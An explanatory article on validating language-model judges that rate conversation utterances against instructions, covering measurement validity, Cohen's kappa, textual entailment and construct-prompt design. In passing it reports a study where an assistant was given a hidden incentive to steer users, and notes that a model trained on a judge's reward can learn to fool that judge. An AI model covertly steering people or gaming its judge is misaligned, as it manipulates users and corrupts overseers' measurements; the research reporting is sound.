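# Using a language model to judge whether an utterance reflects an instruction, and how such ratings are validated

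## What does a judge measure when it rates an utterance against an instruction?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rate text as well as write it. Researchers call a model that rates text an LLM-as-a-judge, or simply a judge. In one common use, the judge rates a conversation one utterance at a time, where an utterance is a single speaker's turn or a marked part of it. The researcher supplies an instruction or a definition, and the judge answers whether the utterance reflects it, usually with yes or no, sometimes with a number on a short scale. Researchers then count and compare the answers much as they would ratings from trained people. Interpreting the counts is a measurement problem, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from psychology and educational testing.

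Suppose a researcher has a model play a sceptical client to see how counsellors handle one. The model's instruction reads: "You are Dana. You sleep badly. You doubt that the plan your counsellor suggests will work." The counsellor suggests a twenty-minute walk every evening, asks what Dana's evenings are like, offers to write the plan down, and mentions that many people notice a change within two weeks. The table gives Dana's four replies, rated by hand on the question "Does this utterance express doubt that the plan will work?"

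| | Dana's reply | Doubt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I walked every night last spring and slept no better." | Yes | A past failure speaks against the plan, though no word for doubt occurs |
| 2 | "I usually eat at seven and then wash up." | No | A plain answer to a question about evenings |
| 3 | "Sure, write it down. I've got a drawer full of those." | Borderline | Agreement on the surface, but the drawer hints at earlier plans that failed |
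| 4 | "Two weeks? That's quicker than I'd hoped. I'll start tonight." | No | Dana accepts the plan and expects it to work |

Replies 2 and 4 both get a no, but only reply 4 breaks the instruction. Reply 2 is compatible with it, since a doubtful person asked about her evenings might well say when she eats. One or two of Dana's four replies pass an expression rating, which is positive only if the utterance shows the property. Three pass a consistency rating, which is positive unless the utterance contradicts the instruction. The difference resembles the one logicians draw between entailment and compatibility, and a researcher who reports that "75% of utterances reflected the instruction" needs to say which rating the judge applied.

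### Two texts that are easy to confuse

The speaker's instruction is the text that told Dana's model how to behave. The construct prompt is the text that tells the judge what to look for and how to answer. Sometimes the second simply contains the first. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had models play patients, students and chat partners, and gave the judge the speaker's own prompt P along with each utterance r. The judge returns J(P, r) = 1 if the two are consistent and 0 if not, and the score for a conversation of T utterances is the average:

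C = (1/T) × [J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + … + J(P, r_T)]

By this formula Dana scores 3/4, or 0.75.

Other researchers don't show the judge the instruction. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models played people with different profiles of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and three other models rated each three-turn segment with the observer form of an ADHD questionnaire. In a third approach, *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) gives the judge one client utterance and the profile facts available to the client at that turn. The judge checks only whether the utterance introduces facts outside that set, so a client could pass on every turn and still behave nothing like the person in the profile.

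Dana's instruction mentions bad sleep as well as doubt, so a judge that reads the whole instruction may give a yes to "I was up at four again", even though it expresses no doubt about the plan. A separate construct prompt avoids this problem, but it can add rules that the speaker never received. If the prompt excludes practical obstacles from its definition of doubt, and Dana's model expresses doubt by listing practical obstacles, the judge's no reflects a mismatch between the prompt and the instruction. It is weak evidence of whether the model followed the instruction.

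Suppose a second client is instructed to be enthusiastic. Both clients could score 1.0 against their own instructions, and the scores would not show that they differed in doubt. To measure that difference, the judge has to apply the same definition of doubt to both.

### What researchers use the ratings for

An experiment that varies a speaker's behaviour needs evidence that the behaviour did vary, which psychologists call a manipulation check. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people sought everyday advice from an assistant under six conditions, some of which gave the assistant a hidden incentive to steer them. Human annotators confirmed on a subset of conversations that the assistant had pursued the incentive or personalisation assigned to it. Without this check, a failure to change people's beliefs could have meant either that people resisted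 or that the assistant never tried. A judge that rates utterances can extend such a check from a subset of conversations to every turn.

Auditors ask similar questions about assistants that someone else may have built. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a simulated user talks with an assistant, and at each turn a judge scores the reply against every principle in the assistant's role specification. The simulated user never sees the scores, so they cannot affect its next message. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), the judge gets the definition of one behaviour, a user's message and the assistant's reply, but no role specification. This design suits an auditor who wants to know what an assistant does, regardless of its developer's instructions.

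Researchers also code existing transcripts this way, including those of people who were given no instruction. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) uses a judge to rate each reply by real therapists on two scales, goal persistence (keeping the conversation on the change the client might make) and relational attunement (responding to the client's feelings and point of view).

A judge's ratings most need to be accurate when they are used as a training signal. Abdulhai and colleagues used consistency scores to reward a simulated speaker after each utterance, and report that inconsistency fell by more than 55%. They had compared their metrics with human annotations beforehand, but a judge's score was both the reward and the measure of improvement, so the judge's errors also affect that figure. Such errors distort the count in a manipulation check, but in training the speaker can learn to produce utterances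 that the judge wrongly rates as consistent.

### Construct, reliability and validity

Doubt is an example of what psychologists call a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is assumed to be reflected in test performance. Doubt has to be inferred from a sentence, unlike the presence of the word "but", which anyone can see. With a simulated client, it seems safest to define the construct as the doubt expressed in the utterance, because a rating cannot show whether the model itself doubts anything.

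Even simple measurements contain error. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) model a measurement of a person's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors are random, as with a slightly tilted ruler, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. If the errors are systematic, meaning they tend in one direction, averaging does not remove them. For example, the heights people report on dating websites are too large on average, and men exaggerate more often and by more than women. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language-model judges, treating random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

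Reliability is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same utterance agree. If ten runs of a judge on Dana's third reply give six yeses and four noes, its rating of that reply is unreliable. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the rating as a measure of the construct. A judge that answered yes exactly when an utterance contained "but" would be perfectly reliable even though it would not be measuring doubt.

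Real judges show a milder version of that failure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on edits that left the construct intact and on small edits that changed it. A good judge should change its verdict only after the second kind. Judges matched for steadiness scored 0.945 on keeping their verdicts after the first kind of edit, but 0.319 on changing them after the second.

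Repeated runs are one way to look for unreliability. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) adds another, agreement between different models, which may rank answers alike but differ in severity. Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero makes reruns more alike, but doesn't show that the rating would stay the same with a different model or wording. Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their account of reliability because they regard it as mainly a concern of qualitative methods. An account of utterance ratings should include it, because a judge is usually tested by comparing its ratings with those of humans.

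### Agreement, and errors in each direction

Suppose two raters each read the same 100 client utterances and mark whether they express doubt.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 utterances, so raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would occur even if neither had read a word. Each says yes 40% of the time, so by luck alone both would say yes to 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the utterances and both would say no to 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

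κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, given how often each says yes and no. When a construct is rare, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high.

Kappa treats the two raters as equals, but a researcher often wants to know how the judge errs. Suppose for now that we know the correct ratings for another 100 utterances.

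| | Truly expresses doubt | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Judge: no | 4 | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of utterances that truly show the construct, here 40/100 = 0.40. Sensitivity is the share of those that the judge marks positive, 36/40 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of the remaining utterances that it marks negative, 45/60 = 0.75. Raw agreement with the truth is 0.81 and kappa is about 0.62, both slightly better than in the first table. The errors in the first table balance, with ten in each direction, but this judge marks 51 utterances as showing doubt when only 40 do, and neither agreement figure shows this bias.

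In practice, nobody has the true values, so researchers use people's ratings as reference labels. For constructs like doubt, those ratings are themselves inferences. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the difficulty in 1955 by imagining a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" checked against a psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist had called an easy-going patient rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and the test may be as good evidence of rigidity as that incident. They also pointed out that a measure can become more trusted than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of warmth, and now nobody corrects a thermometer by touch. A judge could in principle become more trusted than its human labels in the same way, but this would require evidence other than those labels.

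### What counts as evidence of validity

For seventy years, measurement theorists have worked on what such evidence might be. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expectations about who should score high, what should raise the score, and what should leave it unchanged. Investigators test a measure by testing those expectations, and the results can support it to some degree but never certify it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined earlier types of validity into one concept and treated it as a property of what scores mean rather than of the test. His "scores" included judgements and ratings. He also identified two persistent threats to validity. A measure can be too narrow, as when a judge detects "I don't think so" but misses Dana's walks last spring, or it can pick up something irrelevant, such as a gloomy tone.

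In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asked investigators to write out the intended interpretation as an argument and test each step. For Dana, the first step might be from "the judge said yes" to "the utterance expresses doubt", the second from there to "this client was sceptical throughout", and the third to "the counsellors in this study faced scepticism". Evidence for the first step does not support the second or third.

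The profession's reference text is AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint product of two American associations, for educational research and for psychology, and a national council on educational measurement. Its 2014 edition, now under revision, groups validity evidence by source: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. Internal structure concerns how the items of a test hang together, and a single yes-or-no rating has little of it. Agreement between raters is the figure that studies of judges usually report in its absence, although testing theory files it mainly under reliability. For a judge that rates doubt, the kinds of evidence come to this:

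- Content: the construct prompt covers the ways people voice doubt, irony and past failures included, and excludes neighbours such as complaint.
- Response process: the answer depends on the words that convey doubt and does not shift with length, politeness or a stray "but".
- Agreement: independent raters who apply the same definition give the same utterance the same rating.
- Relations with other measures: the ratings rise when the client's instruction calls for doubt, track other measures of scepticism, and stay apart from measures of, say, rudeness.
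- Consequences: acting on the ratings does not cause harm that traces back to a fault in them, such as training clients to repeat "I doubt it" at every turn.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this body of theory to machine learning, where researchers had mainly tested systems by how well they predict labels on new data. They warn that matching an old measure supports a new one only if the old one has support of its own, and that two measures that share a flaw will agree because of it. This warning applies directly to language models used as judges. *LLJ Cards* (2026) applies the same framework to the question of whether these judges' scores can be interpreted in terms of the concept the researcher set out to assess.

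*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language models' skill in second-language teaching, reports a kappa of 0.746 between judge and human raters and calls this strong evidence of validity. Under the scheme above, such agreement is one kind of evidence, and its strength depends on the human labels.

*Rolling With Resistance* had two judges from different model families score a subsample of 491, and they reached a kappa of 0.73 on goal persistence. Kappa had been 0.45 under an earlier wording of the rubric, so the construct prompt is as much a part of the instrument as the model is. The two scales, goal persistence and attunement, were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), which suggests that the judge was not scoring one general impression twice. Attunement ratings averaged 1.56 in sessions that experts had rated high in quality and 0.49 in those rated low. This comparison uses expert opinion of whole sessions,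 a standard outside the utterance labels. The human recheck was less reassuring, because the two judges agreed with each other more than the human raters did. The study makes no claims that depend on any single rater's absolute scores.

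## Is reflecting an instruction the same as entailment?

To give an expression rating, a judge has to decide whether an utterance supports an inference about its speaker. Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference since 2005 under the name textual entailment. Their work provides a definition, labels and good evidence about where readers disagree. However, it applies to instructions only after some rewriting, and it barely applies to a few kinds of instruction.

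In formal logic, one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) points out that language researchers have rarely, if ever, tested systems against that definition. The usual working definition, which appears in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, is looser. A text (the premise) entails a hypothesis if people reading it would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true. Readers may use common knowledge, so "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France".

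A text that does not entail a hypothesis may contradict it or leave it open. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, describes a 2008 contest in which systems had to distinguish these cases. One text reported that falling food prices had pushed inflation down, which contradicts "Food prices are on the increase". Another reported that a tornado had killed four people at a boy scout camp, which leaves open whether the dead were scouts. The contest labelled pairs like the second "unknown", and most later work calls them neutral.

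### Turning a command into a hypothesis

"Doubt that the plan will work" is a command, so it is neither true nor false, and no utterance can entail it. But it can be rewritten as a statement about the speaker that can be true or false, such as "In this utterance, Dana expresses doubt that the counsellor's plan will work." The organisers of the 2008 contest did something similar when they turned the question "How many seconds did it take Tyson Gay to run 100 meters?" into the statement "Tyson Gay ran 100 meters in 9.68 seconds" and asked whether a news passage entailed it.

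The premise should contain the utterance and enough of the conversation to interpret it. For Dana's first reply, it might read: "The counsellor suggested a walk every evening. Dana replied, 'I walked every night last spring and slept no better.'" Most readers would infer from this that Dana doubts the suggestion, which they could not infer from the reply alone.

Wording the premise as a report of what Dana said also avoids a problem that Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, found in the usual definition. People who read "All your base are belong to us" infer from its grammar, not from what it states, that its author is not a native English speaker. Korman and colleagues exclude such inferences, but a judge of doubt or politeness can't, because speakers often convey both through word choice. If the premise is that Dana said these words, the wording is part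 of what the premise states.

Their raffle example illustrates a risk for the judge. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it very likely that John lost, but doesn't entail it. Similarly, when a judge is given Dana's instruction, the instruction makes it likely that she doubts the plan before she says anything. The judge might then rate "I usually eat at seven and then wash up" as reflecting the instruction. The construct prompt should therefore ask what the utterance itself gives a reader reason to infer.

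Entailment also has a direction. A reader can infer from "I doubt a walk will help" that Dana doubts the plan, but can't infer from her doubt that she will bring up last spring's walks. A judge that checked whether the instruction entails the utterance would reject nearly every reply, including the good ones. What the instruction entails is useful for checking the test itself. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a judge upholds a recorded failure only if the instruction that the model saw clearly entails the requirement it failed. The same check would catch a construct prompt that excludes practical obstacles from what counts as doubt when Dana's instruction contains no such rule.

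### From news passages to conversations

The 2008 contest used 1,000 pairs, of which 50% were entailments, 35% unknown and 15% contradictions. The best system reached 68.5% accuracy with these three labels. An easier version merged unknown and contradiction into "no entailment", which is the same division an expression rating uses, and the best accuracy was 74.6%.

Welleck, Weston and colleagues applied the three labels to chat in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). Natural language inference (NLI) is now the more common name for the task. Their sentences came from conversations in which people played characters described by a few lines, such as "I have a pet dog". The researchers reduced each line, and many of the utterances, to a simple fact, and labelled two sentences an entailment if they shared a fact. Greetings and unrelated remarks were neutral. Contradiction included not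 only logical conflict but any two lines that the same character would be unlikely to say, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. Sharing a fact is symmetrical, so this dataset only partly respects the direction of entailment.

Welleck and colleagues then trained a classifier on the pairs and used it to rerank a chat model's candidate replies, lowering the score of any that contradicted the character. On a test about what characters have, such as pets and cars, reranking reduced the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the description from 32.5% to 9.0%. They did not penalize neutral replies. *Q²* (2021), which tested another method on the same dataset, counted neutral utterances as inconsistent on the grounds that an utterance should have a basis in the character's description or the earlier conversation. "How are you today?" is neutral under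 both schemes, but only the first accepts it.

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used entailment to sort texts into categories for which they had no labelled examples. They turned the label "anger" into the hypothesis "this text expresses anger", and made a second hypothesis from the word's dictionary definition. A text received the label if it entailed either hypothesis. They trained their classifier on existing entailment data, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, so it too gave expression ratings. *BTZSC* (2026) still benchmarks this approach, now alongside prompted language models.

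A construct prompt gives a language-model judge much the same question as Yin and colleagues' hypothesis, but can also include context, definitions and exceptions. This similarity doesn't show whether the judge draws the inference or merely matches shared words.

### One conversation, several scores

Suppose a client with Dana's instruction produces ten utterances. Three express doubt, six are silent about it and one contradicts it. The average expression rating is 3/10 = 0.3. The average consistency rating is (3 + 6)/10 = 0.9. Two other clients show that the choice can reverse a ranking:

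| Client | Express | Silent | Contradict | Expression | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Client B never shows doubt and has the best consistency score, while Client C shows the most doubt and has the worst. The difference between a client's two scores is the share of silent utterances, so reporting both scores lets readers work out the shares of all three categories.

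Recent work with language models often leaves the choice implicit. Abdulhai and colleagues preferred a language model to a trained classifier because classifiers may miss subtle contradictions. But their judge, which they use to measure what they call prompt-to-line consistency, gives one of only two answers, with no separate answer for utterances that are silent on the instruction. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) uses one scale from 0 to 5, where low scores mean substantial conflict with the character and high scores require clear expression. If silent utterances fall in the middle, client A averages 60% of the maximum and client B averages 50%. A client who alternated between doubt and enthusiasm would also get 50%.

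The judge in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) rates consistency from 1 to 5. Its prompt also includes suggested considerations, such as whether the response "reflects" the expected agenda and "conveys" the expected social attitude, which concern what the response expresses. If a reply neither expresses nor contradicts the agenda and attitude, one judge could reasonably give it a 3 and another a 5.

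In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) question simulated people at length and look for contradictions. They note that an agent who keeps answering "I'd rather not say" would get a "vacuously high" score, so they combine the non-contradiction rate with the share of turns that contain a substantive answer. They use the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. An agent that evades 45 of 50 questions and never contradicts itself scores 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18. This works well for interrogations, where every question calls for an answer, but much of the silence in a counselling session isn't evasion.

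### Did the speaker have an opportunity to comply?

Dana does nothing wrong by expressing no doubt when the counsellor asks what time she eats. Some instructions state the conditions under which they apply. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test of instruction following, puts these in a separate class, with the example of formatting rules that apply only if the model uses a certain markup. In *SEQUOR* (2026), the judge checks each turn only against the constraints active at that point. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, requires the judge to choose between "Followed" and "Not Followed" and to count any omission as a failure, so it has no separate label for a reply that had no occasion to follow a rule.

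Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, tested whether assistants with long-term memory apply rules that a user mentioned once in passing. Their judge marks each rule as applied, violated or not applicable, and the pass rate is applied/(applied + violated). If the judge marked all six of client A's silent utterances as not applicable, the pass rate would be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. But if two of the six came straight after the counsellor had proposed a plan and asked for Dana's view, they were missed opportunities, and counting them as failures would lower the rate to 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5.

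The same ten utterances have now produced 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. For a study of how counsellors cope with doubt, 0.3 seems the most relevant figure, because it describes how much doubt the counsellor met. For a study of whether the model follows instructions, 0.5 is fairer, but it depends on a second judgement about which turns offered an opportunity. It would be safer to make that judgement from the preceding turn alone, because a judge that has already seen a silent reply may be too quick to decide that there was no opportunity.

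Liu and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by creating situations that plainly call for the behaviour, so that leaving it out is a violation. In one scenario, a user mentions that every public-facing endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) must limit how often people can call it. Later the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. Code without a limit fails, even though nothing in it contradicts the rule.

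### Instructions and utterances that fit badly

A client can follow an instruction such as "Never mention your medication" without any utterance expressing it. A consistency rating suits this case better, but a client whom nobody asks about medication will pass easily. A pass is better evidence of compliance in Liu and colleagues' tests of bans, which use requests whose obvious solution is the forbidden one. For example, after banning a risky programming function called eval(), a user asks for code that evaluates typed-in arithmetic.

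Instructions about process can leave no trace in the answer. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example "read each file individually". A model that skimmed the files could write the same answer as one that read each of them, so no rating of the answer can show whether the model followed the instruction.

One utterance rarely settles whether a speaker has a standing trait, such as "You are introverted". Welleck and colleagues would count a remark that is unlikely given the trait as a contradiction. Kim and colleagues leave personality out of their contradiction check because real people are often, for example, both extroverted and fond of staying at home. Their caution seems right for single utterances. A trait is a pattern of behavior, so it is easier to rate particular signs of it in each turn and look at how often they occur.

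Judging roles raises a similar problem at the start of a conversation. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), which evaluates spoken dialogue models, the judge records the first utterance that is in role and the first one after it that is out of role. Opening small talk doesn't count as entering the role.

Another difficulty is that an utterance can suggest more than it literally says. "Most of the passengers survived" would be true if everyone had survived, but a reader infers that some died, because otherwise the writer would have said "all". Linguists call this an implicature. Researchers argued early on over whether entailment tasks should include such inferences. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, one side wanted precise rules about which inferences count, and the other wanted to count whatever ordinary readers infer. Most later datasets took the second approach. It also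 seems better for rating doubt, since a client who says "Well, some of your ideas have helped" may be expressing doubt through the word "some".

Irony shows why a judge needs context. Korman and colleagues observe that "Bill is so responsible" normally entails that Bill is responsible, but not when the sentence before it says he was late because he forgot his alarm again. Added information often cancels a conclusion in conversation, although it never cancels a valid conclusion in logic. A judge that saw only Dana's "Sure, write it down" would not know about the drawer full of earlier plans.

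### When a judge counted reports as assertions

If Dana says, "My sister thinks these plans never work," the doubt is her sister's. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much the difference between expressing a view and reporting someone else's can matter. It re-examined an experiment in which teams of three language-model agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in another each agent received its teammates' full outputs. A judge compared the outputs with six facts, including the destination, and flagged any incompatible statement as an error.

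With full broadcasting, the average share of facts flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues had at first taken this as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others. But an agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" would also have triggered the flag. For the re-scoring, three judges from different companies labelled every fact in 1,832 saved outputs. An output could assert a wrong value, attribute one to another source, give only correct values, or not address the fact. Rodrigues fixed the analysis plan before the first call. For the teams in the main comparison, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the majority labels gave these rates:

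| | No messages | Full broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value only attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Original judge's flags | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |

The 95% interval for the change in asserted errors runs from −0.046 to +0.004. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city. The new judges reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted mentions, so the old judge's weakness is not the whole explanation. The old judge identified which values appear in a text, but the study required identifying which values the writer accepts. Counting mentions also penalises agents for openly reporting a conflict.

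Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim. It is less clear whether broadcasting has a small effect on asserted errors. In 40 new trials per condition, with Claude models as judges, the difference was −0.051 when two judges had to agree that a value was asserted and +0.016 when one was enough. There are no human labels yet, and some outputs are hard to classify, such as a planner's summary line that reads "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)". The main comparison also had only ten broadcast trials. Still, the rise of 0.220 in attributed values is more than fifty times the upper end of the interval for asserted ones, so the results don't support the original interpretation.

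In Dana's case, the hypothesis should likewise state whose doubt it is, and the judge should have a separate label for doubt that the speaker only reports. Context still matters, because people sometimes quote someone else to avoid saying something themselves.

### Readers who go on disagreeing

The definition of textual entailment relies on a typical reader. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether such a reader exists. They asked 50 people to rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets, using a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

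The researchers tested whether disagreement came only from carelessness, which should scatter the ratings for a pair around a single point. They fitted one model with a single cluster of ratings and another that allowed several, then checked how well each predicted ten ratings per pair that they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one. The extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back ratings, so the splits were not accidents of the sample. For instance, people disagreed over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

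In a smaller experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory and acknowledge that longer texts are more tiring to judge. But the ratings also split more clearly into separate groups for sentences and paragraphs than for words, which tiredness alone would not readily explain. So readers may need context to recognise irony and still disagree once they have it.

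When people disagree about a label, sometimes only one side is right. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes inference questions that usually had only one correct label, but on which people disagreed because they found it hard to imagine an alternative scenario. Better instructions or a second look might resolve those disagreements, but might not resolve one about Dana's "I've got a drawer full of those".

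Dataset builders have often filtered out contested examples. The organisers of the 2008 contest discarded every pair on which their three annotators disagreed, and Welleck and colleagues built their most reliable test set from pairs where at least two of three annotators confirmed the label. A system's accuracy on such data is weak evidence of how well it judges borderline utterances. Suppose six of ten careful readers hear doubt in Dana's reply and four don't. A majority label of "yes" is a convenient summary, but a judge that answers "no" has not made the same sort of mistake as one that finds doubt in her mention of dinner time. It is better to keep the six-to-four split in the reference labels.

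A judge's uncertainty is no substitute for that split among human raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the human ratings with the probabilities that BERT, a leading language model of the time, assigned to each label. BERT was sometimes certain about items that divided people, and uncertain about items they agreed on. Current judges are far more capable, but if a judge answers yes in six of ten runs, that still measures the judge's variability, and only human ratings can show whether readers vary in the same way.

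## How is a judge that rates every utterance built?

In practice, a judge is a short program that calls a language model. The program splits a conversation into utterances, puts each one into the construct prompt, sends the prompt to the model, reads a label from the answer and averages the labels. Each step involves a choice that can change the final score, even if the model and the conversation stay the same.

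### What the judge sees

The judge usually rates a whole turn, because splitting a turn can destroy its meaning. Dana's reply "Sure, write it down. I've got a drawer full of those" expresses doubt, but if its two sentences are rated separately, the first reads as agreement and the second as a remark about what is in a drawer. However, if a turn counts as doubtful whenever any part of it expresses doubt, a client who writes longer replies has more chances to be rated doubtful. Researchers who compare two speakers should therefore check that their turns are about equally long.

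The judge needs at least the preceding message, as Dana's first reply shows, but more context isn't always better. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses an experiment in which a model coded students' comments on a text less accurately when it also saw the text. Pita infers that the model had been matching vocabulary and that the extra words disrupted this. The model may also have sometimes rated the text instead of the comment. It seems best to try several amounts of context on utterances that people have already rated.

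### Whose words count

The judge prompt also needs to specify whose traits to count. The one in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* includes a reminder to count only traits that the assistant claims for itself. According to the study's instructions for human raters, "I love going on walks with my dad" implies that the speaker has a father, but "Going on walks with your dad sounds like a great idea" does not.

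Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested whether models can work out who is speaking. Each item has a line by a known character, a reply by an unknown one, and profiles of four or five candidates. The dialogues come from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to different audiences. Zhou and colleagues removed very short replies and every item on which one model, Qwen-max, gave the right candidate a probability above 50%, which left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the right candidate first in 68.8% of the remaining items and in its top two in 92.6%.

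Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8% on a separate set of 50 items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently answered wrong, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. Still, people found most of these items easy. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability of being the speaker and Ron 10%, on the grounds that the measured tone was more like hers.

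Some items look faulty. One lists Huck Finn and Huckleberry Finn as different candidates, and another marks Tywin Lannister as correct although the accompanying analysis supports Tyrion. The results also cover only models up to mid-2025, and scores had been rising quickly, from 33.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 40.9% for GPT-4o and 58.2% for GPT-4.1. Only a rerun would show whether the much stronger models of late 2026 have closed the gap, so 69% is not a safe estimate of what a current judge can do.

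*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) trains a model to read all of one speaker's turns and pick that speaker's biography from three. It uses a model rather than human judges because earlier studies had found that people did worse than automatic methods at this task.

Most utterance judges don't need to identify the speaker, since the program has a record of who wrote each turn and can put the name in the prompt. Speaker identification matters more when speaker labels are missing or wrong. But a judge that is given the speaker's name could still make the Harry Potter error if it gives more weight to a sceptical tone than to what the speaker says.

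### A complete construct prompt

The prompt also needs a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and a set of labels. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, used three kinds of label. Their prompts asked whether a post was offensive (yes or no), whether a tweet was positive, neutral or negative, and how much of an emotion a headline contained on a scale from 1 to 7. A scale can separate mild doubt from despair, but a 4 means little unless the prompt defines it. For Dana, named categories are more useful, because they can keep silence apart from acceptance. A full prompt might read:

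> Below are a counsellor's message and the reply from Dana, a client. Rate only Dana's reply, using the counsellor's message as context.
>
> **Question.** Does the reply express Dana's own doubt that the counsellor's plan will work?
>
> **Definition.** A reply expresses doubt if its words, read in context, give a reader good reason to conclude that Dana thinks the plan may not help.
>
> **Include** open disbelief, past failures that Dana holds against the plan, obstacles that Dana gives as reasons it will fail, and irony that conveys doubt about the plan.
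>
> **Exclude** complaints about sleep unrelated to the plan, plain answers to questions, requests for information, and rudeness.
>
> **Labels.** Choose one.
> EXPRESSES: Dana expresses doubt about the plan.
> REPORTS: Dana only passes on someone else's doubt.
> ACCEPTS: Dana conveys that the plan will work, and expresses no doubt.
> SILENT: none of these.
> If Dana agrees to try the plan but also expresses doubt, choose EXPRESSES.
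>
> **Answer format.** On the first line, copy word for word the shortest passage from Dana's reply that supports your label, or write NONE if the label is SILENT. On the second line, write only the label.
>
> The counsellor's message is: [preceding message]. The reply to rate is: [Dana's reply].

This wording is an illustration, and a researcher would have to test it against human ratings. With it, the judge should rate Dana's first reply EXPRESSES, the second SILENT and the fourth ACCEPTS. Under the rule about mixed replies, "Sure, write it down" isn't enough to determine the rating of the third, and the judge still has to decide whether mentioning the full drawer conveys doubt.

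Both kinds of rating come from one set of labels. The expression rating is 1 for EXPRESSES and 0 for everything else, and the consistency rating is 0 for ACCEPTS and 1 for everything else. The judge's prompt leaves out Dana's own instruction, because including it could make the judge too likely to find what the reply is supposed to show.

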